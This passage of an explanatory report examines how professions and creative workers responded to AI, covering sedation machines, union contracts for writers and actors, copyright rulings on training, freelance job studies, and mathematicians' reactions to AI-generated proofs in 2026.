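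The ban partly supports the Teamsters' argument, since a human driver would probably have recognised the closure. But California restricted the cars only on freeways, where they had failed, and will lift the restriction if Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. The union's proposal would have required an operator on every road, regardless of the trucks' record.

### Telling public protection from self-protection

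Outsiders can't observe a profession's motives for warning against a machine, and the profession gains from the warning whether or not the machine is dangerous. If it would say the same thing in either case, the warning by itself tells the public nothing about the danger. A selfish warning can still be true, so it makes more sense to examine the rule that the profession wants. Four questions help:

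- Has the profession said what evidence would satisfy it, and does it accept the machine once outcomes match?
- Does it compare the machine with what people would otherwise get, which may be no service at all?
- Does the rule cover only the cases where the danger is greatest?
- Do people with no income at stake reach the same conclusion?

The anaesthesiologists' case is moderately strong. They asked for more safety data, which a manufacturer can supply, and the FDA shared their concern about deep sedation. Their case is weaker when the machine is compared with a nurse and older drugs, which many patients would otherwise have had, because the machine did better on oxygen levels during colonoscopies. The rule also covered relatively healthy patients having routine examinations, for whom an anaesthesiologist on site was hardest to justify.

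Sedasys left the market too soon to show whether anaesthesiologists would have accepted it once its outcomes matched theirs. The closest evidence comes from research on doctors who give propofol without an anaesthesiologist. Mandarino, Gribaudo and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Non-Anesthesiologist-Administered Propofol Sedation for Outpatient Endoscopy in the Healthcare System*, compared sedation with and without an anaesthesiologist at a Milan hospital. They found similar complication rates and blamed resistance largely on "professional politics". The study came from a gastroenterology department, which has an interest in doing without anaesthesiologists, and its evidence is weaker than its conclusion suggests. Among colonoscopy patients matched for age, weight and health, 9 of 256 had a complication without an anaesthesiologist, compared with 1 of 174 with one. That difference could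 be due to chance, but it is too early to say that outcomes match.

The Illinois law does worse. It gives programs no way to qualify through good results, so even an excellent one would need the legislature to change the law. It covers people with mild anxiety as well as suicidal patients, and makes no exception for people who can't find or afford a therapist. Utah's legislators considered the same technology and chose to require disclosure instead. The Illinois law also stops a licensed therapist from supervising a chatbot that talks to clients. This may protect clients from careless supervision, but it prevents one therapist from serving hundreds of people and taking work from other therapists. None of this shows that therapists are insincere, and the danger to vulnerable people is real, but protecting therapists' incomes explains the breadth of the ban at least as well as safety does.

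Professions reply that trials miss rare failures, and they are right about the arithmetic. If Sedasys caused an emergency needing an anaesthesiologist once in 1,000 uses, there would be about a 61 percent chance of no such emergency among the 496 patients sedated with it in the main trial. *One year experience with computer-assisted propofol sedation for colonoscopy* (Lin, La Selva and colleagues, 2017) reports 2,677 colonoscopies in routine use at a Seattle hospital, with no serious complication from the sedation and no rescue by an anaesthesiologist. Five of the researchers had been consultants for the machine's maker. Even taken at face value, the result is compatible with a true rate as high as one rescue in about 900.

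To check for rare failures, the FDA required a further study of 7,430 patients, in which two rescues would have been enough to keep the specialist on site. If one patient in 1,000 needed rescue, the study would have had about seven rescues on average, and the chance of seeing one or none would have been only about 0.5 percent. So the possibility of rare failures is a good reason to introduce a machine gradually and keep counting failures, but not to exclude it permanently.

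The professions also argue that people can be held accountable for their work. A negligent doctor can lose their licence, and the New York judge could fine two lawyers over the cases ChatGPT invented. But a machine's owner can be punished even though the machine can't. California took Waymo off the freeways, for example, when there was no driver to blame. The professions' argument is stronger against a chatbot whose maker denies that it offers therapy, because nobody has accepted responsibility for its advice.

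## Actors, writers and artists: job loss and unconsented use

Nobody needs a licence to write a film or illustrate a book, so creative workers can't use licensing rules to keep AI out of their trades, as some professions can. They have relied on union contracts and copyright law instead. Many fear losing work to AI and also object that companies trained it on their work without permission, and either complaint can be justified without the other.

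### How the complaints differ

In *First, A.I. came for the artists*, Meyer (2023) described making a flyer for his hobby band with the image generator Midjourney. Months later he saw a very similar figure in another band's AI picture and concluded that both pictures had copied the same source. He doubted that his band would have paid a designer, but thought that new designers had probably lost many clients like him. The artist whose figure he copied and the designer he didn't hire are probably different people, so paying one would not compensate the other.

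Workers can lose jobs to AI even when everyone whose work it copies has consented. In 2025 the family of the late actor James Earl Jones let the video game *Fortnite* use an AI version of his voice for Darth Vader. The American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, still filed a labour complaint. It accepted the family's right to consent, but said the company had replaced voice actors' work without bargaining over it.

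People can also object to the use of work without consent even if they have no job to lose. The heirs of a dead novelist, for example, can object when a company downloads the novels from a pirate website.

Employment terms such as minimum pay or limits on replacing people address job losses, while licences, payment and a right to refuse address the use of work without consent. Licence fees go to the copyright owner, which for employees' work is usually the employer. Film studios generally own the scripts they commission, and newspapers own their reporters' articles. A studio could therefore sell its scripts to an AI company with full legal consent and pay the writers nothing, unless their union had bargained for a share.

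### Screenwriters

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents film and television writers, went on strike on 2 May 2023 over pay, staffing and AI. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the WGA demanded that studios not use AI to write or rewrite scripts, use its output as source material, or train it on members' work. The strike ended in September, after nearly five months.

WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* explains to members the strong terms that writers won on scripts. AI-generated text does not count as literary material. A studio may give a writer an AI-generated screenplay, but it must disclose that AI generated it and pay the writer as the first author. Without this rule, a studio could generate a poor draft for almost nothing and pay a writer the lower rate for rewriting it. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but a studio can't require them to.

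The writers' union reserved the right to argue that its contract or other law already prohibits training AI on writers' work, but it did not win a ban.

In April 2026 the writers agreed a new four-year contract without a strike, and Associated Press (2026) reports that 90 percent of those voting approved it. The contract keeps the 2023 terms and adds one on AI training. If a studio licenses scripts to an AI company, it must notify the union in writing and, if asked, meet to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any".

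The full text of the WGA agreement limits this duty to cases where the AI company is unaffiliated with the studio, pays for the licence and is training a commercial system open to the public. A studio can train its own private model on the same scripts without notifying anyone under this clause. Writers also get no right to refuse or be paid. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* said the change made licensing "slightly more onerous" for studios, which seems about right.

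### Actors

Film and television actors went on strike from July to November 2023, and most of the public supported them. The actors were worried about digital replicas, computer-generated copies of a real actor's face, body or voice. Their 2023 contract required consent for many uses of a replica but had large exceptions. Their 2026 contract closed some of these exceptions (Association of Talent Agents, *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement*, 2026).

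| Use of AI | 2023 contract | 2026 contract | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering an actor's recorded performance | No new consent needed if the change stays within what was scripted, performed or recorded | "Scripted" covers only a script the actor received by the last day of performing the scene | Changes within that script |
| Dubbing an actor into another language with a replica | No consent needed | Consent needed if filming starts on or after 1 July 2027 | Productions that start earlier |
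| Using a replica that the producer did not make | Consent needed, pay negotiable | At least the daily minimum, plus repeat fees where a human would get them | Pay above the minimum |
| Using a replica during a strike | No express ban | Banned where the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work | Uses that need no consent |
| Using an invented AI performer in a human role | Notice and bargaining | Also requires "significant additional value" | What that phrase means |
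| Licensing performances to train AI | No duty to notify the union | Notice and a meeting, as for writers | Whether actors get paid |

Some of the new protections are weak. For example, producers must now have a reason for asking to scan an actor, but they don't have to volunteer it.

The clause on invented performers, which the contract calls "synthetics", matters most for jobs. A synthetic does not copy any identifiable person, so a producer needs nobody's consent to use one. The best-known example is Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress". TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that the union was expected to propose that producers pay into a fund whatever a human would have earned in the role. This "Tilly Tax" would have removed the wage savings from using a synthetic. Studio sources said it was unacceptable because studios' use of synthetics was still hypothetical.

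The union instead got a process in which a producer who wants to use a synthetic must notify the union, bargain, and show that the synthetic adds significant value compared with both a human actor and a digital replica of one. If they can't agree, the union can go to arbitration, and the damages may exceed the wages the producer saved. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, expects the process to take about a month and thinks the uncertainty will deter producers.

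That may be true while few producers want synthetic performers. A studio that planned to cast them in many roles would have reason to take one case to arbitration, and a ruling in its favour would remove much of the uncertainty. The tax would probably have protected the union better, because it would have cost producers the same however good synthetics became.

Members raised little opposition to the 2026 contract. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that more than 90 percent of votes were in favour, on a turnout of about 19 percent. In 2023, according to SAG-AFTRA (2023), 78 percent were in favour, on a turnout of 38 percent. The higher approval rate doesn't necessarily mean that actors liked the 2026 contract more, because only about 17 percent of eligible members voted for it, compared with about 30 percent for the earlier one.

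Film directors bargained over AI while also adopting it. *DGA Members Ratify Four-Year Contract* describes a similar promise of talks about AI training licences in their 2026 agreement, and an employer-funded programme to teach directors to use AI.

### Video-game performers

SAG-AFTRA's video-game performers went on strike in July 2024, mainly over AI. One dispute was whether AI protections would cover performers whose movements game companies record with sensors to animate characters. The union feared that companies would treat these recordings as mere data. The union suspended the strike in June 2025, and 95 percent of those voting approved the contract the next month.

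The games contract lets companies make and use digital replicas of performers if they first tell the performers how they will use the replicas and the performers consent. Performers can suspend their consent during a strike, so a company can't generate new material from the strikers' voices. Musicians could not block the use of stockpiled recordings during their 1942 recording ban. The contract does not stop a company from designing a character that needs no human performer.

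### Newsrooms

Journalists at Politico, an American political news company, have won the clearest ruling so far on an AI clause. Their union contract required 60 days' notice of technology that would substantially affect members' jobs. It also required that AI used in newsgathering have human oversight and meet the newsroom's ethical standards. In 2024 Politico published live AI summaries of the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate. It later gave subscribers a tool that wrote policy reports. Staff who tested the tool with organisations they had invented said it described lobbying by these made-up groups.

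In November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken both parts of the agreement. He wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, could not yet match human work on accuracy and accountability. That finding depends on how well the AI performed, so a more accurate tool checked by an editor might comply. Politico would still have to give notice, but notice only gives a union time to bargain.

The New York Times Guild, which represents the newsroom of *The New York Times*, made protection against AI one of its demands in its 2026 contract campaign. The newspaper is itself a leading critic of AI companies' use of work without consent. It sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training on its articles, and in 2025 it licensed its journalism to Amazon for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year. It also lets its staff use AI for tasks such as drafting summaries and headlines. These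 positions are compatible because the company is defending its copyright and the union is defending jobs. But any money won in court would go to the newspaper, and reporters would get a share only by bargaining for it. At *Le Monde* in France, journalists receive a quarter of the revenue from its licensing deals with AI companies.

### What courts have decided about training

American copyright law allows some copying without permission under a doctrine called fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, how much was copied and the effect on the original's market. A use is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning that it does something new with the material.

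In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled for AI companies within days of each other but for different reasons. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a model on books was highly transformative and therefore fair use. He also allowed Anthropic to buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. But he did not excuse the company for downloading millions of books from pirate websites to build a permanent library.

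In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled against 13 authors because they presented too little evidence of harm to their market. He added that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with competing works. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) stresses that both decisions depended on their particular facts. It also cites a May 2025 report in which the US Copyright Office concluded that some training may be fair use and some may not.

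Chhabria's argument connects the two complaints by making lost sales part of the case against copying, but it would not protect anyone from a model whose maker had licensed all its training material.

After Alsup's ruling, Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. The Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that a judge gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement pays about $3,000 a book, before legal fees, for more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91 percent of them. The judge rejected objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' fees were too high, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026).

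Anthropic's settlement is the largest payment that creators have won from an AI company, but it compensates them for piracy, not for training. Under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic could have lawfully trained on the same books by buying one second-hand copy of each. No one had to show that a writer had lost work.

In September 2026, copyright owners won the first American appeals court decision on AI training. Ross Intelligence had used summaries of legal points from Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters, to train a rival search engine. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Ross shut its service in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "an ordinary copyright case" and held that the use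 was unfair because Ross wanted to use the material for a very similar purpose and compete directly with Westlaw.

Novelists and illustrators can also argue that AI models compete with them. But their case is harder, because Ross built a substitute for one product, whereas a general AI model does many things besides writing novels. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, which produces new text or images. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the decision extended copyright too far and damaged fair use, which authors also rely on.

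European courts have also disagreed. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised German song lyrics and could reproduce them. The same month, the High Court in London rejected the main copyright claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. Getty had already dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain.

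The next major American ruling may come from a group of cases against OpenAI in New York, including the one brought by the *Times*. In October 2026, the unions for writers, actors, musicians and directors filed a joint brief supporting the newspaper. As of early November, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) described the question of training on copyrighted work as unsettled.

### Measured effects on work and income

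The best evidence on lost work comes from online freelance marketplaces, which record individual jobs. The economists Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied Upwork before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Compared with freelancers whose work ChatGPT affected less, those in writing-related work got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 percent less. After image generators appeared, freelancers in design and similar work got 3.7 percent fewer jobs and earned 9.4 percent less. Experience and a good record did not protect freelancers from these losses.

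Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu examined more than a million job advertisements on another large freelance platform, up to July 2023. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, advertisements for writing had fallen by about 30 percent compared with work that depended more on manual skills. Advertisements for image work fell by about 17 percent after image generators appeared. These drops are much larger than the changes on Upwork, but advertisements show what customers want to buy, while the Upwork study followed individual freelancers, who could turn to other kinds of work.

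The evidence for translators goes back further. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared 695 American local labour markets and found that translator employment grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. They estimated that without machine translation, there would have been about 28,000 more translation jobs by 2023. Most of this shortfall came from employers creating fewer new jobs rather than cutting existing ones.

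Surveys report larger losses but are less reliable. In an early 2024 survey by Britain's Society of Authors, 26 percent of illustrators and 36 percent of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI. Fewer than 800 people took part, and members who had lost work had more reason to respond.

The freelance studies are good evidence that AI reduced demand for some routine creative work within months. They don't show AI's current effect, because the tools of 2023 were far less capable than those of 2026. They also give no figure for Hollywood, where the number of jobs has fallen for other reasons. The WGA summary of the 2026 contract attributes the loss of writing jobs to "industry contraction" and does not mention AI as a cause.

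### How artists on DeviantArt reacted

Those studies measure lost work, but an experiment by DeviantArt, a website where artists display and sell pictures, allows a more direct look at the consent complaint. On 11 November 2022, DeviantArt launched an image generator called DreamUp and, by default, made every picture on the site available for AI training. Artists protested, and some closed their accounts. DeviantArt reversed the default after two days.

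*Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) measures how artists' posting changed after the launch of an image generator. It compares 4,388 digital artists, whose style of work the generator can easily produce, with 559 artists who make physical objects such as jewellery and dolls. None of them used AI in their posted work, and the site had featured all of them before 2021. Comparing the two groups from 2021 to 2023 helps separate the effect of the launch from other changes that affected posting by all artists.

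After the launch, digital artists posted 21 percent fewer works than they would have had they followed the craft artists' trend. Since the average before the launch was 1.43 works a month, this is roughly one work fewer every three months. The result depends on the statistical method. A simpler calculation gave a drop of 12 percent, which could be due to chance. Versions that limited the influence of unusually prolific or erratic artists gave drops of 10 to 19 percent.

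Lin looked at 1,467 artists who also posted on Instagram. Their posts on DeviantArt fell by 24 percent, but those on Instagram hardly changed. If they had been producing less because they were losing commissions, posts should have fallen on both sites. They also held back their best work no more than the rest. This supports Lin's explanation that artists were withholding their pictures from a site that had put them into AI training without asking.

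Other explanations are possible. AI pictures filled DeviantArt over the same period, which could have discouraged even artists who didn't mind the training from posting there. Craft artists also posted slightly more after the launch, which accounts for some of the gap. But the study leaves out the strongest reactions, because its data don't include artists who had deleted their accounts.

Lin cites two other studies with similar results. After the Chinese art platform LOFTER introduced an image generator, artists posted 40 to 50 percent fewer works, and posting did not recover after the platform removed the generator. When a stock-photo website released 25,000 images for AI research, the photographers who took them cut their new uploads by 40 percent. A company that trains on people's work before asking permission may therefore get less new material to train on.

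### The companies' case and the creators' answer

AI companies argue that a model learns from published works much as a person does, and that nobody needs permission to learn from a book. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, defends training as fair use. Judge Alsup accepted the comparison with human learning and said the authors might as well complain about schoolchildren being taught to write well. Judge Chhabria rejected it because a pupil can't produce countless competing books in almost no time. The comparison also doesn't excuse piracy, since a person who learns from a book is still expected to buy or borrow it.

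The companies' other main argument is that AI gives more people the means to create, and there is good evidence for this. According to Lin, DreamUp produced three pictures in a minute for less than ten cents a prompt, and established DeviantArt artists who adopted AI posted 55 to 60 percent more works. Meyer's band got a flyer it probably wouldn't have paid for. These gains are a reason not to ban the tools, but they don't resolve the complaint about consent, because a model trained on licensed pictures could offer the same benefits.

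The companies' argument therefore depends on whether licensing is practical. They say a model needs far more works than anyone could license one by one. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, told the New York court that strong licensing markets already exist. Deals with large owners support this. In 2024, HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 a book for a three-year training licence. There is less evidence that licensing could work for an illustrator with a few hundred pictures scattered across the web, who might receive very little and would need an organisation to collect the money.

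The screenwriters' union and the AI companies both overstate their case. In its magazine, Written By, the union describes AI models as built on "mass theft" and claims that all their value comes from the stolen material. No American court has held that training is theft, and the models' value also depends on engineering and computing power. The companies treat the legal question as settled, although the courts have left it open. OpenAI has itself accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of training on the output of OpenAI's models without consent.

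## Mathematicians in 2026: a profession with no employer to bargain with

Unlike novelists and illustrators, academic mathematicians publish their work free for anyone to read and use, and universities pay them to teach and do research. When AI models began to solve major open problems in 2026, mathematicians had no sales to lose, and most had no contract with the companies that made the models. They responded mainly with declarations, pledges and advice.

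### The Leiden Declaration

In September 2025, about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists met at Leiden University in the Netherlands to discuss the automation of mathematics. At the end of the week, 16 of them began to draft a statement (Columbia News, *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*). They published it on 2 June 2026 as the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026).

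The authors asked mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, to take full responsibility for anything they publish with its help, and to give credit only to people. They wanted publishers to let researchers refuse the use of their papers for AI training, and governments to regulate the industry and pay for public computing. They also said that mathematicians' joint projects with companies should meet the same standards as other research, so a press release could not replace a reviewed paper. One of them, Jim Portegies, gave Scientific American an example of what they disliked. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its model AlphaProof had solved three hard competition problems, but its methods did not appear in a journal until more than a year later.

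The International Mathematical Union endorsed the Leiden Declaration, and 4,445 people had signed it by late November. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers attended the workshop but did not sign. He says in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* that disagreement with any specific point was not his main reason.

The declaration did not ask mathematicians to give up AI. It acknowledged that although they have a recognised voice in universities and public policy, they have "no comparable role in the corporate decision-making" that increasingly affects their subject.

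### A protest, a pledge and an advisory group

AI models improved quickly that summer. In August, leading mathematicians met at OpenAI's offices and discussed what would be left for people to do. One of them, Daniel Litt, told a reporter that human expertise in mathematics might be "totally lost", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. In September, OpenAI announced that a new model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow.

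On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a protest. Tao (2026) posted the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* and explained that they had written it within about a week because the matter was urgent. The medallists argued that companies were using open problems to measure their models, while mathematicians want problems solved for the sake of understanding. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) reports that more than 7,000 people signed within a week. One of the two responses came from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who predicted that the objections would not age well. He noted that mathematicians had already accepted computer-assisted proofs and proofs too long for any one person to absorb.

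The Association for Human Mathematics (2026), a new organisation that announced itself the same week, went further than the medallists. It asked its members to commit publicly not to work for AI companies and not to publish AI-generated text. Members may also promise not to use AI in core mathematical work. The association charges no dues, which makes it easy to join but leaves it without money for a campaign. Its working groups deal with teaching, hiring and journal policy.

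OpenAI responded to the medallists by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine unpaid members include Gowers. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) insists that the group is free to criticise OpenAI in public, but AGMAI states that it has no decision-making power at any company.

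The group's first task was urgent because OpenAI had a large stock of unpublished proofs. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reported on 21 September that the new model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. The group asked mathematicians what OpenAI should do and received over 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) first asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use, then advised those that already had significant results to release them as soon as possible, with proper citations and money to help people understand them.

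### The release of 6 October

A week later OpenAI published hundreds of results at once. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which customers can buy.

Reports of the release gave different totals because some counted papers and others counted groups of papers. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) explains that OpenAI published 722 papers in 372 groups. Reports of "more than 350" or "nearly 400" results refer to the groups, and "over 700" refers to the papers. Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026) gives 719 manuscripts, which fits the original 722 minus three that OpenAI removed because of a sign error.

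Not every paper settled a famous problem, although Häggström (2026) wrote in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event* that each one did. OpenAI said the 372 results either resolve open problems or make substantial progress on them, a description repeated in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The model tried about 4,000 problems, so it succeeded on roughly 9 percent if each result answers one problem.

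OpenAI followed only some of AGMAI's advice. The group wanted a summary of the model's reasoning for every result, but OpenAI published ten summaries. The group also wanted the papers in an archive that no AI company controls, but OpenAI put them in its own repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and said it was looking into alternatives.

Many mathematicians were impressed. In The Straits Times' *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'* (2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a human author of one proof would get "an instant Fields Medal". In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens called the results "almost unbelievable". Roman Sauer found that two "deeply creative" solutions used a favourite technique of his, and concluded that mathematicians must "radically expand our view of what a mathematician is and does". Xiaolei Wu read the list during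 a family holiday in China and saw that it included almost all the major open problems in his field. He wrote that the rest of the day "felt long".

### Five objections

Some mathematicians worried most about how young people would learn. A supervisor traditionally gives a student a problem that is hard for a beginner but not hopeless. The student learns by solving it, publishes the solution and uses the paper to get a job. Henry Bradford, another contributor to the collection, doubted that bright young people would still have a reason to spend years acquiring the skill. Supervisors can keep setting such problems, but a student who solves one may no longer be able to publish the solution. In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, Pachter (2026) replied to the medallists that mathematics had not nurtured its students well before AI either, which may be true but doesn't help today's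 students.

Mathematicians also complained about missing credit. AGMAI had asked companies to cite whoever first published an idea, even if the model found it independently. One of OpenAI's papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, found the paper's citations "often irrelevant and confusing". OpenAI has promised better citations. The complaint about citations is mostly a performance objection, since a better model could find the right sources, but Henry Wilton also objected that the papers name no authors.

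Wilton called it a "basic financial injustice" that companies had built valuable models from reasoning that mathematicians published for free. This is a complaint about consent, but mathematicians have a weaker claim to payment than novelists do, because they publish so that others can learn to reason from their proofs, and copyright covers the wording of a proof rather than its ideas. Their complaint about access is stronger, because OpenAI used a shared literature to build a model that most of them could not use.

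Checking the papers takes other people's time. By 8 October, Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, had confirmed the main results of 300 manuscripts. Someone still has to make sure the computer checked the intended theorem and find the new idea in the proof. Moshkovitz thought the Unique Games paper "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without AI's help. Wilton expected that checking and digesting the results he cared about would take months. This burden too should shrink as models improve, because clearer writing and more computer checking would reduce it.

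Wilton's main objection was that open problems are a shared resource, which mathematicians have built up over decades or centuries. They give mathematicians long-term goals and a way to measure progress. 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises a similar argument from the medallists, who compared important problems to landmarks and lighthouses. Solving a problem has always used it up, but people worked slowly and usually developed new methods and questions along the way. A model that solves hundreds within weeks leaves no time for this. The objection is one of principle, because the loss grows as the model gets better. Mathematicians can pose new problems, as Nicholas Williams pointed out in the same collection, but they would have to do so faster than the models solve them.

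### Aaronson's reply

The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release the next day. Its *Statements* (2026) said that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done", called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) rejected the idea that companies should leave open problems alone. Aaronson is a computer scientist at the University of Texas who worked on AI safety at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024. He is married to Moshkovitz, and the release also settled a question that he and a colleague had posed in 2007. He argued that mathematical problems are open to anyone who wants to try them, even "a hated corporation", and that nobody had explained why restraint would serve the public and not just mathematicians' careers. He added that nobody could enforce restraint, because anyone with a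 subscription would soon have similar models.

The association's sentence is accurate in one respect, since AGMAI had asked companies to stop this kind of testing. OpenAI's paper on Aaronson's question is dated 5 October, six days after that request, although the model may have found the proof earlier. But people rarely ask for pure research before someone does it. Aaronson imagined the English mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian mathematician, who had requested his strange new identities. The association also claims to speak for mathematicians in general. Once the results existed, AGMAI wanted OpenAI to release them quickly, and said that a clear plurality of those who replied supported its recommendations.

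Aaronson's second argument goes too far. The October statement gives the public little reason to care, but the Association for Human Mathematics argues elsewhere that mathematical progress depends on human expertise, which people develop by writing and thinking carefully. Aaronson himself expects practical benefits from the 372 results once mathematicians understand the ideas in them. If AI discourages people from acquiring that understanding, the public could lose some of those benefits. How much it would lose depends on whether AI can also explain and apply what it proves. Moshkovitz had some success getting an OpenAI model to piece together claims scattered across the paper.

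OpenAI's motives deserve the same scrutiny as the mathematicians', because impressive proofs advertise its products. AGMAI had warned companies against using mathematical results as marketing. Under Aaronson's principle, OpenAI may attempt any problem, but the principle doesn't settle how the company should publish its solutions. Aaronson agreed that mathematicians should press AI companies to behave better.

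Events in November supported his third argument. On the 20th, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, obtained with the company's models. The proof came with 17.4 million lines of Lean code, according to Aaronson (2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP and VNP are different, a central conjecture about which calculations are inherently slow. The second proof appeared later the same day as the first, according to Aaronson (2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). If either company had held back, the other could still have published a proof. Restraint would have required all the leading companies to agree, and probably those about to catch up as well.

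By December some mathematicians had turned to what they could still decide for themselves. Braverman (2026) argued in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that asking what will happen to mathematics makes mathematicians spectators, and that they should ask what they will make happen. Aaronson, who published the essay on his blog, introduced it by asking computer scientists how one of their main conferences should change.

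### What early-career mathematicians said

Most of the well-known participants in these disputes had secure jobs, so three mathematicians at MIT asked graduate students and postdocs, who work on temporary contracts, for their views. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports 268 replies from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. About 85 percent of the respondents were graduate students.

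Of the 266 who answered the question, 69.9 percent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Someone whose chance fell from 90 to 85 percent would count the same as someone who had given up, so this does not mean that 70 percent plan to leave. The question did not mention AI, although an earlier one did, and some respondents may have been thinking of the ordinary shortage of academic jobs. The survey, which Brandenberger and colleagues call an "informal temperature check", spread through mailing lists, group chats and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to answer.

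The survey ran from 17 September to 8 October, and almost everyone replied before OpenAI released the 372 results on 6 October. The answers therefore show the mood shortly after the Navier–Stokes announcement.

Many of the same people used AI. Of the 181 who reported how they got a subscription, 62 percent paid for it themselves. One respondent would have preferred never to use AI but felt pressure to keep up with colleagues who did, and promised to follow any limits the whole field agreed on.

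### Why mathematicians had so little leverage

Mathematicians could not use the tactics that had worked for other groups. No law requires a licence to prove theorems, so they could not keep a machine out as anaesthesiologists did. A strike would have hurt universities and students, but not OpenAI, which obtained almost all its results from a single AI agent and a single prompt. A union could bargain with a university over how many posts to keep, but the university does not control what OpenAI releases.

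The association's promise not to work for AI companies is the nearest thing to a strike. It could matter if the companies depended on a large supply of mathematicians, but they seem to need only a few and can pay them well. The promise is also hardest on young mathematicians, who have the least secure jobs and so the most reason to want one at an AI company.

Mathematicians could also stop sharing their work, as musicians refused to make records in 1942. But record companies needed new recordings, whereas AI companies have already trained their models on a large body of published proofs. Some survey respondents had begun to keep unfinished research to themselves, for fear that someone would use AI to finish it first. This secrecy harms their colleagues more than it harms AI companies.

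Reputation gave mathematicians some influence over OpenAI, which wanted them to admire its results. The company sought outside advice only after 25 of the most famous mathematicians had criticised it. Their criticism got them a promise of better citations and funding for workshops, but OpenAI kept testing its models on open problems.

Mathematicians still decide whom to hire, what to publish and how to train students. In September, 24 mathematicians met at Harvard to recommend changes to doctoral programmes, according to Harvard CMSA's *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI* (2026). Thirty-two people attended a second meeting in October. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) urges departments to reward a wider range of scholarly work and give priority to students and early-career researchers. It also recommends partnerships with AI companies, which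 the association's members have promised not to work for.

### Losing an identity and losing an income

Occupational identity is the part of a person's sense of self that comes from their work, including what they believe they are good at. A professor with a permanent post earns the same salary whether a person or a model proves the next theorem, but Williams wrote that the ability to solve problems had been "a distinguishing feature of being a mathematician", and that its passing was sad for people who like solving them. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) described "a complicated mix of feelings" when OpenAI announced a result on a problem that had occupied him for a couple of years in graduate school and led to some of his proudest work.

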